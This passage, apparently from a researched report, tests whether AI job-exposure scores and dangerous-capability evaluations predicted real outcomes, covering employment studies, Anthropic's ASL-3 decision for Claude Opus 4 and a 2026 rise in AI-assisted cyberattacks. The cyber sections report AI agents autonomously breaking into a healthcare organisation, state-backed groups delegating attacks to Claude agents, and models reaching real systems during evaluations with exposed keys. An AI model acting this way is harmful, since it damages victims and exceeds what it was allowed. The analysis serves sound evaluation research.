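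Reilly and colleagues also found, by giving the agents one-sentence hints, that they often had the knowledge they needed. An expert would often know which hint to give, but a novice might not. An agent that fails both alone and with a novice could therefore still succeed with an expert, and testing its skills separately might not reveal that difference.

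## Did past exposure scores predict what happened to jobs?

Governments count jobs every year, so economists can compare exposure scores with later changes in employment. The best-known automation scores date from 2013, which is long enough ago to test them.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne concluded that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Researchers then applied their scores to many other countries, including Finland and South Africa. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) retraced how Frey and Osborne got the 47% figure.

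1. With a group of machine-learning experts at an Oxford workshop, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand. The question was whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks of the job, assuming that enough data was available. They labelled 37 occupations automatable, including accountants, taxi drivers and fast-food cooks, and 33 not automatable, including surgeons, plumbers and waiters.
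2. They picked nine O\*NET traits to represent three things that machines found hard. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
3. They trained a classifier to predict the 70 labels from the nine traits, then used it to give 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
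4. They called an occupation "high risk" if its probability was at least 0.7, and counted everyone who worked in it.

The scores for more than 600 occupations are extrapolated from opinions about 70 others. Frey and Osborne chose the 70 because they were highly confident of the labels, but Coelli and Borland doubt some of them. Accountants interview staff, interpret records and advise managers, and it is hard to see how the experts agreed that a machine could do all that in 2013. The experts also assumed that the necessary data would be available, which left out the work of collecting it. Of the 13 professional and technical occupations they labelled automatable, 12 rate average or above on "getting information", so people in those jobs often collect the data themselves.

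The classifier's results didn't always match Frey and Osborne's reasoning. They argued that dexterity protects a job from automation, but across all the occupations, jobs that need more dexterity got higher probabilities of automation. Maids and housekeeping cleaners got a probability of 0.69, even though they were among the 33 occupations that the experts had labelled not automatable.

Maids scored just below the cut-off, so every maid counted as safe. Tyre repairers scored 0.70, so all of them counted as high risk. Using their own employment figures, Coelli and Borland classify 48% of jobs as high risk at the original cut-off of 0.7, 64% at 0.5, 31% at 0.9 and 17% at 0.95. There is no technological reason to prefer any one of these cut-offs.

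A rival estimate by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, who used workers' own reports of their tasks, put only 9% of US jobs at risk. Coelli and Borland think the gap between this figure and the higher one mostly reflects coarse data, because the survey behind the 9% sorts workers into only 39 occupational groups. The gap is therefore not a good measure of the error from scoring whole occupations.

### The test against employment

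Coelli and Borland tested whether employment grew more slowly from 2013 to 2018 in occupations with higher scores, not whether 47% of jobs had vanished. They used 701 occupations and gave larger ones more weight.

On their own, Frey and Osborne's scores predicted slower job growth. Over the five years, an occupation they rated certain to be automatable grew by about 6%, which was 6.6 percentage points less than one they rated certain not to be (p = 0.006).

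Economists might have known this without the scores. Since 2003 they had sorted jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is cognitive or manual. Coelli and Borland added these categories to the regression and, in a separate version, added an index of how routine each job is.

| Predictors in the regression | Effect of Frey and Osborne's score (points) | p-value | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
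| Score alone | −6.6 | 0.006 | 2.4% |
| Score and job categories | −2.7 | 0.345 | 8.4% |
| Job categories alone | | | 8.2% |
| Score and routine index | −1.6 | 0.704 | 5.4% |
| Routine index alone | | | 5.3% |

Once the regression includes the older job categories, the score explains an extra 0.2% of the variation. Most of its apparent success came from office and sales jobs, which were already grouped in the older "routine cognitive" category. Employment in that category grew by about 1%, compared with 11 to 12% in the other three, and 81% of the category's employment was in occupations that Frey and Osborne had called high risk.

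Controlling for the older categories is reasonable here, even though a control can remove a real effect, as it did in the example of AI and cognitive work. The test is whether the score improves a forecast, and an economist in 2013 could have used the older categories for free. Frey and Osborne had also written that existing frameworks seemed inadequate, so this tested a claim they had made.

The scores may still have had a useful effect, since the 95% confidence interval with the categories included runs from roughly −8 to +3 points. Single occupations can also strongly affect a weighted regression. For example, Frey and Osborne had put personal care aides at high risk, but the number of aides nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million. If the period starts in 2010, when the O\*NET data was collected, the score's effect without the categories is −7.1 points, which is not significant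 at the usual 5% level. With the categories, the effect turns slightly positive.

Five years is also a short time to test a claim about a decade or two. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, extended the comparison to 2019–2024. Average employment fell by 3% in high-risk occupations, fell by 6% in moderate-risk ones and rose by 8% in low-risk ones.

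This looks like a partial success, but the averages are sensitive to outliers. They cover only 70 occupations (a different 70 from the hand-labelled ones) and weight each equally, so prosthodontists count as much as customer service representatives. The high-risk group includes fashion and other models, who scored 0.98 and whose number rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk average falls from −3% to about −6%, level with the moderate group. The medians, calculated from the published tables, are −3.5% for high risk, −7.5% for moderate and +0.5% for low.

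The scores separated low-risk occupations from the rest, at least weakly, but didn't separate high-risk occupations from moderate-risk ones. Broady and colleagues didn't compare the scores with the routine categories, and the pandemic fell in the middle of their study period. Their results therefore can't overturn Coelli and Borland's finding that the scores added little.

### Potential and prediction

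Frey and Osborne had already written in the original paper that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They estimated the share of employment that computers could replace, from a technological point of view, "over some unspecified number of years". How many of those jobs were actually automated would depend on wages, regulation and demand.

This is a fair defence against anyone who takes the surviving jobs as proof that the 47% was wrong. It is less convincing given the rest of the paper, where Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline and wrote that computers would probably replace the highest-scoring occupations "relatively soon". And if the scores make no prediction about employment, as this defence holds, governments shouldn't have used them to plan for job losses.

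If we accept the defence, we need a different test: whether machines became able to do the jobs with high scores. Broady and colleagues' tables allow a crude version of this test because they list an "AI applicability" score alongside each automation score. Tomlinson and colleagues built the applicability score from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. It is higher when people bring a larger share of an occupation's activities to Copilot and when Copilot handles those activities better.

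| Occupation | Probability of automation (Frey and Osborne) | AI applicability in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Cement masons | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Across the 70 occupations, applicability averages 0.29 in the low-risk group and 0.17 in the high-risk group, the reverse of what Frey and Osborne's scores would suggest. The occupations come from the two extremes of the Copilot ranking, which exaggerates the contrast. A chatbot also can't represent all of automation, and robots may eventually do physical work such as roofing. Still, the experts of 2013 expected creative and intellectual work to be automated last, and language models could do some of it before machines could do much on a building site. The scores may have predicted technical potential less well than they predicted employment.

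Offshoring is an earlier case of the same gap between what could happen and what did. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, describe a prominent 2009 attempt by the economist Alan Blinder and others to measure which US jobs companies could move abroad. About a quarter were classed as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate.

The growth in these jobs shows that a large "vulnerable" share implies little about how many jobs will disappear. Employers also have to find it worthwhile to move the work, and a job can lose some tasks abroad while demand for the rest of it grows. The growth doesn't prove the measure was useless, because the jobs might have grown faster if none of them had been open to foreign competition.

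### Scores weighted by observed use

Massenkoff and McCrory, who work at Anthropic, tried to narrow this gap by measuring what people do with AI. Their "observed exposure" measure starts with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible for a language model, alone or with extra software. A task counts only if people use Claude for it often enough in their work. It gets full credit if they hand it over completely and half credit if they work on it with Claude. A job's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

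Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the week on data entry that companies automate with Claude, 30% on letters that people draft with Claude's help, and 30% on work that nobody uses Claude for. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

The new scores are much lower than the old ones. In computer and mathematical jobs, 94% of tasks are feasible according to the Eloundou scores, but Claude covers only 33%. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, while 30% of workers are in jobs with no coverage. Authorising drug refills, for example, is rated as feasible but doesn't appear in the conversations with Claude, perhaps for legal reasons.

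To validate the measure, Massenkoff and McCrory compared it with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of employment growth from 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. On that trend, a programmer's job, at 75% exposure, would be projected to grow about 4.5 points less than a job with no exposure. The Eloundou score alone has no such relationship with the projections. Massenkoff and McCrory call the link slight and take it as "some validation".

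Agreement with government job projections does little to validate exposure scores, because a projection is another estimate. The government's analysts and the people who build exposure scores may share beliefs about AI, so their agreement could reflect a shared bias. The projections may also pick up declines that were under way before language models existed. Massenkoff and McCrory note that past official projections got the direction right but added little to a straight-line extrapolation of earlier trends.

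A bit of arithmetic shows how loose the connection is. If a score correlates at r₁ with a projection, and the projection correlates at r₂ with what later happens, then the score's correlation with what happens can lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If r₁ = 0.3 and r₂ = 0.5, the correlation between the score and the outcome could be anywhere from −0.68 to +0.98, so a score could correlate positively with a reasonably good projection and still correlate negatively with the outcome. These projections can't be fully tested until 2034.

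### Whose use counts?

Observed exposure also depends on who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut, who showed that the choice of platform can change an estimated employment effect, trace the problem to the mix of users. They divide each occupation's share of a platform's conversations by its share of US employment:

representation = share of conversations / share of workers

Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of workers but account for 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer app, about 9 times their share of employment. Among companies that connect to Claude through its programming interface, they account for 52% of use, or about 15 times their share of employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but account for 0.7% of conversations, a ratio of 0.08.

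Collecting more conversations from the same users would describe Claude's customers more precisely, but those customers still wouldn't represent the workforce. The mix of customers also changes over time. Between Anthropic's first and fifth data releases, 14 months apart, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Anthropic launched a coding tool and changed its prices in that period, so part of the movement probably came from new customers rather than new abilities.

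Yin and Ogut then rebuilt the score with each occupation weighted by its share of the workforce. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the ranking. The score's link with the official projections shrank from 0.70 to 0.38 points of growth per standard deviation of exposure. By this calculation, 45% of the link offered as validation came from the make-up of Claude's user base.

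The reweighting may overcorrect, because it treats all of programmers' overrepresentation as a sampling problem. Programmers are overrepresented partly because AI is unusually good at programming, which an exposure score should capture. Yin and Ogut therefore use the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range, assuming that the biases they can't observe run in the same direction as the one they can.

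*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* combines Anthropic's usage data with OpenAI's, which should make a score less dependent on one company's customers if the two companies' customers differ in relevant ways. But both datasets miss people who use neither product. They also miss workers whose employers have already replaced them with software, because those workers no longer do the work that would show up in the data. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data is better evidence of AI helping the workers who use it than of AI replacing workers. None of the platform measures they tested had a correlation above 0.41 with how much workers in each occupation reported using AI.

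### Young workers since ChatGPT

The most-discussed evidence that scores for exposure to language models predicted an actual outcome comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study. They use the Eloundou scores to sort between 3.5 and 5 million US workers into fifths by exposure. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew only slightly less than employment overall, by about 4% compared with 6% from November 2022 to June 2026.

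Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen since 2022 by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grown by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a 19% shortfall, because the exposed jobs had 0.89/1.10 = 0.81 times as many young workers as they would have had if they had kept pace with the rest. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed.

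This is better evidence than agreement with a projection, since the scores date from 2023 and most of the outcome came later. But no forecast in 2023 specified this age group, and anyone who checks enough subgroups will find one in which the exposed jobs did badly, so the early results could have been partly luck. The later data are more persuasive, because the shortfall kept growing after the first version of the study came out in August 2025, from 15% in the data available then to 19% in June 2026.

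Comparing the headline figures gives a different impression of the trend, because the measure changed. In November 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues led with a 16% decline, from a regression that adjusts for shocks to individual firms. The 19% figure doesn't include that adjustment. They now prefer the unadjusted estimate because it requires fewer modelling choices, and they report that the adjusted estimates were more sensitive to how they cleaned the data.

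The gap's history is harder to interpret. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell back to its starting level by November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It has fallen by roughly another 17 points since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if the pandemic boom were only reversing, the fall should have stopped when the gap returned to its old level.

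That is a good argument against one explanation, but the speed of the fall barely changed. A fall of 13 points in about 29 months is 0.45 points a month, and continuing at that rate for the next 43 months gives a further fall of 19 points, about what happened. Extending the trend from 2020 would therefore have predicted the later fall without any information about ChatGPT. A trend starting in 2018 would have predicted no change, so the success of this rival explanation depends on the starting date. Remote work is another possible explanation, though its role appears smaller in the payroll data than in Lambert and Schindler's data.

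The payroll sample also differs from the national workforce. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows *more* growth for young people in exposed jobs. Revisions to the survey's population weights may explain some of this. For now, the finding is fairly secure for young people in white-collar industries but doubtful as a national figure.

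### Results that found little or nothing

Studies of unemployment have mostly found no effect. Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with no exposure, and found no significant change in the gap since ChatGPT's release. They estimate they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. They did find a barely significant 14% drop in the rate at which 22-to-25-year-olds start jobs in exposed occupations.

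Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied June to August 2026 because it might be the first summer in which enough employers used AI for an effect to show. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion. They also found some sign of higher unemployment in 2026 in occupations where remote work was more available.

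In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment followed about the same trend in firms that used AI intensively as in other firms. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), an analysis that Yale's Budget Lab published the same month found no clear link between AI use and employment.

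These results conflict less than they seem to, because unemployment includes only people who want work and have none. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a shop assistant or goes back to university isn't counted. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 2%. Hiring into exposed jobs can therefore slow a lot while unemployment barely moves, so the payroll study isn't evidence of mass unemployment, and the unemployment studies don't show that nothing has changed for young programmers.

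Some studies report much larger effects. Dominski and Lee (2025) used models such as GPT-4o to rate exposure, and they update the score as AI improves. According to Lund and colleagues' summary, a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. At that rate, employment changes in two occupations 50 exposure points apart would differ by at least 28 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with payroll data in which employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs kept growing.

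A job's average exposure score may also be the wrong predictor. Hampole and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* covers exposure to AI and machine learning from 2010 to 2023, mostly before chatbots. Demand for labour fell in jobs whose tasks were more exposed on average, but it fell less when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could put more effort into the others. Two jobs with the same average score could therefore have different outcomes, as the data scientist and the surveyor did.

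### What a fair test needs

Disagreements about whether a score "worked" often arise because its makers left details of the prediction unspecified. They need to name the outcome in advance. Employment, hiring, pay and unemployment can all move differently, and a score will rarely fail if matching any one of them counts as success. If the claim is only about technical potential, researchers should test whether machines can do the work by having them try it.

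They also need a date. A forecast over "some unspecified number of years" can never be shown to be wrong. A date also protects the forecaster, because nobody can then say a ten-year prediction has failed after only five.

To test whether an exposure score predicts job changes, researchers have to fix the score before those changes happen. Updating it makes sense for describing current AI, but a language model that rates occupations in 2026 may have been trained on reports of which ones shrank in 2025. Usage data has a similar problem, because a company that cuts its junior staff may start using more AI as a result. The same caution applies to Frank and colleagues' combination of five scores. Lund and colleagues report that it predicted unemployment risk much better than any single score, but it gave more weight to the most informative scores. If Frank and colleagues chose those weights using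 the same unemployment data, some of the improvement comes from hindsight, and only later data can show how much.

Finally, the test needs a **simple rival**, such as the routine categories, the share of graduates or the previous trend. A useful measure of what the score adds is

gain = 1 − (squared errors with the score / squared errors without it)

Suppose that past trends predict growth of 4%, 2% and −3% in three occupations, and the actual figures are 1%, 3% and −7%. The squared errors add up to 9 + 1 + 16, or 26. If adding the exposure score changes the predictions to 2%, 2% and −5%, the sum falls to 1 + 1 + 4, or 6, and the gain is 1 − 6/26, or 0.77. On new data the gain can be negative, meaning the predictions would have been more accurate without the score. An ordinary regression on past data can't show this, because adding a predictor never lowers the share of variation the regression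 explains.

| Test | Score fixed beforehand? | Outcome | Simple rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | Yes, in 2013 | Job growth, 2013–2018 | Routine and cognitive categories |
| Broady and colleagues (automation risk) | Yes, in 2013 | Job growth, 2019–2024 | None |
| Massenkoff and McCrory (projections) | No, it uses data from 2025 | An official projection for 2034 | None |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Mostly, in 2023 | Young people's employment, 2022–2026 | Graduate share, remote work, interest rates |

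Coelli and Borland's test comes closest to the standard, but they had to choose the outcome and the date themselves, and the score did not predict better than the rival measure. The Eloundou score has done better against the share of graduates, but not decisively. Controlling for that share halves the gap for young workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main sample. In a second sample of firms, it shrinks the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 points aren't statistically significant.

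A cleaner test would take little work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish updated employment figures for each occupation every month, and the 2023 scores are public. Anyone could use those scores today to predict employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in December 2028, make separate predictions from the trend and the share of graduates, and later check which came closest to the actual figures.

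## Can dangerous-capability scores be checked against real events?

Economists can test exposure scores against new employment figures every month, but safety evaluators have no comparable data. The harms they worry about most are very rare, developers act to prevent the harms that high scores point to, and people who misuse AI hide what they did. Cyberattacks are a partial exception because they happen frequently, and evaluators can compare their results with some real events from the autumn of 2026.

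### Quiet years prove little

Suppose AI-assisted biological attacks happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is

e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which n years without an attack would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. After three years without an attack, the upper bound is still about one attack a year. Few people think the rate is anywhere near that high, so they learn almost nothing from three years without an attack. The bound would fall to 0.3% a year only after 1,000 such years. That was the median expert's estimate for a large human-caused epidemic in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey.

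A few years without an epidemic are also little help in choosing between forecasts. In that survey, the median estimate rose to 1.5% a year if AI matched the top virologists. Someone who initially thought 0.3% and 1.5% equally likely would, after three years without an epidemic, put the probability of the higher figure at 49.1%. A single epidemic in those three years would instead raise that probability to about 83%, though investigators would still have to work out whether AI had contributed.

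The formula also assumes a constant rate, but developers release more capable models every few months. Years without incidents when people had only GPT-4 are weak evidence about the risk from a model released this autumn.

More realistic experiments can't fully make up for the lack of real events. Uuk and colleagues argue that for the most dangerous properties, researchers may never be able to show responsibly that a result holds outside the laboratory. They say this limits the evidence but doesn't suggest that the capability is absent.

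### Warnings that change outcomes

If a developer believes a high score and acts on it, the predicted harm may never happen. Suppose ten models score high on a test and ten score low. Without safeguards, each high-scoring model would cause six serious incidents and each low-scoring one would cause two, so the test correctly identifies the more dangerous models. The developers then add safeguards that prevent 90% of the incidents from the high-scoring models, leaving six in total, compared with 20 from the low-scoring models. Anyone who checked the scores against these totals would wrongly conclude that the low-scoring models had the more dangerous capabilities.

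Exposure scores have a milder version of this problem. A student might avoid a job because it has a high score, but no employer is obliged to protect the job.

One remedy is to run trials with the safeguards switched off, as Active Site did in its laboratory. Another is to count attempts instead of harms. A developer can compare the dangerous requests that filters blocked with what the model could do in tests. But a blocked request shows only what someone wanted, and researchers can't tell whether the answer would have helped.

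### Hidden misuse and untested models

The bound of 3/n assumes that investigators detect every attack and trace it to AI. If they do so only a fraction d of the time, the bound becomes 3/(nd). With d at 10%, three years without a known case are compatible with up to ten attacks a year. Uuk and colleagues warn that the worst cases of AI systems escaping control may be impossible to detect or attribute, and that monitoring is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

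Developers can see some misuse in their own records, but only of their own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes this limit in Anthropic's threat data and adds that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being monitored. In Anthropic's data, the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6%. Mishcon de Reya takes this to mean that attackers have moved on to more serious uses, but some may have switched to another provider's model, and Anthropic's records can't show which explanation is right.

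An attacker who picks another model may pick one with fewer published tests. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released no information on whether they had tested their models for biological risk. They noted that OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies could say how it would do on Anthropic's bioweapons planning trial. So even if investigators traced a case of misuse to a particular model, that model might have no earlier score to check against the case.

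### Was Anthropic wrong about Claude Opus 4?

Among biological risks, Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 comes closest to a warning followed by a check. In May 2025 the company released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as the first release under the standard. Classifiers monitored conversations in real time and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related help. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems.

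When Anthropic announced the measures, it said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. Its policy required the stricter standard if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had not established that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not reached the threshold.

In Active Site's trial, which began the following month, the group that could use Opus 4 with the safety classifiers off did no better on the main outcome than the group without AI.

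This result arguably counts against Anthropic. The threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, and 82% of the participants came from science, technology or mathematics fields, according to Hong and colleagues. Participants could also switch between the leading models of three companies, so if all of them together didn't help much, Opus 4 alone probably wouldn't have helped more. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that validating its concerns would take large-scale evidence from an actual laboratory, and said that it was co-sponsoring such a study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Since Anthropic asked for this kind of evidence, the negative result should change its mind at least a little.

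How much this result should change someone's mind depends on what counts as significant help. Nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. That split is about 2.5 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the completion rate. Someone who had put the chance of a doubling at 20%, with no effect as the only alternative, should lower it to about 9%. But Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate of a 1.42-fold gain favours neither possibility, because in ratio terms it is halfway between them (the square root of two is 1.41).

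The nine finishers in the laboratory trial make a fivefold gain about 33 times less likely than no effect. Ho and Berg discuss a fivefold threshold for "total uplift" in the planning trial that Anthropic described in the Opus 4 model card. They couldn't tell where the number came from, and pointed out that five times the internet group's baseline of 25% would be 125%. If Anthropic meant a fivefold gain in the laboratory, the laboratory trial comes close to ruling it out. But if it meant the whole path to a weapon, a doubling in planning and a 2.5-fold gain in the laboratory would be enough, and the trial's results are compatible with a laboratory gain of that size.

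The defence of the decision rests mostly on what Anthropic knew and claimed. In May 2025, neither its own trials nor the benchmarks could rule out the risk. Hong and colleagues published their results nine months later, and they say the trial may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Participants couldn't study outside the sessions, for example, and didn't have specialised biology software built on top of the models.

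Leaving out needed safeguards would also have been much worse than adding unneeded ones. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add moderate computing costs and block some legitimate questions. Suppose that, if the model were dangerous, the safeguards would prevent harm 100 times as large as these drawbacks. The safeguards would be worth having whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%, so a fall in that probability from 20% to 9% wouldn't change the decision.

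That argument is sound, but it applies too broadly. Unless Anthropic was more than 99% sure that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was safe, the argument would also have justified the same safeguards for that model, which the company had decided didn't need them. A precautionary rule needs a stated probability of harm below which it no longer applies. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers state the maximum risk they will accept as a probability and a severity, partly because outsiders could then see whether the standard had been weakened.

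On balance, the trial gives little reason to doubt the decision to add the safeguards, but it does weaken the claim that the safeguards show Opus 4 was dangerous. It also offers only weak support for the tests behind the decision, since a model that did very well on written tasks gave novices no clear advantage in the lab.

### The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen often enough that changes in their rate can be measured. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* gives 204 "nationally significant" incidents in Britain for the year through August 2025, about 17 a month. If such incidents happen independently, the monthly count will usually vary by about four by chance, so a doubling to 34 would stand out within a month. Biological attacks are so rare that a doubling in their rate could go unnoticed for centuries.

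Hacking tests also resemble the real activity more closely. David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that an attacker gets an unambiguous signal of success when an exploit works (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A model gets the same signal on a practice network.

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Security professionals had built these frameworks to test their clients' defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored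 groups use it. The frameworks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC found them fast, thorough and cheap, but also noisy and therefore easy to detect.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack in which an intruder gave an AI agent the name of a healthcare organisation in Argentina and told it to find a way in, without saying how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database queries.

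The size of the rise is less certain. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports a Reuters survey of 16 security companies that saw breaches increase by 30% to 100%. The article's opening claim that breaches have doubled matches only the top of that range. One of the companies, Sygnia, reached capacity on 29 October, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Sixteen companies that sell help with breaches aren't a random sample, and their clients may have become quicker to ask for help. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, also mentions a large number of false alarms, so the number of alerts is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

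The rise also took time to detect. On 22 September, Martin wrote that nobody had observed an increase in attacks comparable to the record pace of software patching. Six weeks later, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, Martin (2026) wrote that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks after that, the NCSC dated the rise to September, so anyone who had scored the earlier warnings at the start of November might have called them false alarms.

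### What had tests and forecasts said beforehand?

The most useful forecast is the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. It uses standard terms for probability, such as "highly likely" for roughly 80% to 90%. The table compares the forecast with what the NCSC and others reported in autumn 2026.

| | Forecast in May 2025 | Reports from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
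| Methods | More attacks through existing techniques, not new ones (highly likely) | Known weaknesses, exploited faster |
| Attackers | A wider range of states and other groups (highly likely) | Criminals and state-sponsored groups |
| Models | Most groups would use or adapt commercial and open models (almost certain) | Cheap open models and illegally resold access |
| Automation | Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 (unlikely) | Agents automate simple break-ins |
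| Timing | Between 2025 and 2027 | A marked rise from September 2026 |
| Scale | More frequent and more intense, with no figure | 30% to 100% more breaches in one survey |

This is a good record on methods and models, where the agency could easily have been wrong. The agency deserves less credit for predicting more frequent attacks, which almost everyone expected. The NCSC also supplied much of the evidence that its own forecast came true, and its analysts may have noticed what they were looking for. CrowdStrike, a security company, offers some independent support. Johnson reports that one of its analysts told a conference the company is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents.

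But the agency based its forecast on expert judgement, not on a model's score. The capability tests have a more mixed record. In Google DeepMind's 2025 test, a Gemini model was much better at avoiding detection than at exploiting vulnerabilities, whereas the attacks of 2026 were good at exploiting vulnerabilities and bad at staying hidden. The model was an early one and the challenges were hard, but anyone using those scores to predict which stages AI would help with most would have got the order wrong.

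Later tests matched real events more closely. *Frontier AI Accelerates Cyber Attacks*, a web summary, describes an exercise in which Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 18 steps (56%) of a simulated attack without help, for £65 a run. Models had made almost no progress on such attacks 18 months earlier. No model finished a whole scenario, and their activity set off alerts that defenders could see. The real events that followed in the autumn can also fairly be described as cheap, persistent, noisy and incomplete.

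Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin reported in September that they mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Those accidents may have been a better indication of what happened in the autumn than any dangerous-capability score.

None of these tests predicted when attacks would rise. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance said in June 2026 that AI would transform cyber operations in months, not years, which was right but vague. The necessary capability already existed. ISACA, a professional association for IT security and audit, describes a Chinese-backed group that had Claude agents do 80–90% of the work in each operation, with people stepping in at four to six points. Anthropic says it disrupted that campaign in November 2025, ten months before the general rise. CrowdStrike's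 analyst said that many attackers use older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. The software around the models and criminals' access to it probably changed in between, so even a perfectly accurate score for a new model couldn't have predicted the date of the rise.

Developers mostly test their newest model to decide how to release it. The autumn's attackers didn't need the newest model, because an older one with a good framework was enough. To anticipate them, evaluators would have had to test widely available models with the frameworks criminals were likely to adopt, and repeat the tests as those frameworks improved. Stelling and colleagues similarly say that better scaffolding can call for new safeguards even if the model stays the same.

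There is no numerical prediction of scale to check. Britain's nationally significant incidents had already more than doubled in the year to August 2025, before the frameworks became common. That count isn't the same measure as the 30% to 100%, but someone who had looked at the previous trend and expected another bad year would have been about as close to that range as anyone using a capability test.

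### More flaws, but mostly old ones in use

The tests did predict one large change. AI has become very good at finding software flaws, though so far this has mostly involved defenders. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported in November that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

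If the share of flaws exploited held steady at 1.4%, the number exploited roughly doubled, from under 700 out of fewer than 50,000 to 1,400 out of 100,000. This is hard to reconcile with Martin's November report that exploitation had not risen in step. The two claims may differ because they cover different periods or define exploitation differently. Criminals can use one flaw against thousands of victims, so neither the share nor the number measures how many attacks occurred. The share for 2026 may also grow as attackers start using flaws that researchers published late in the year.

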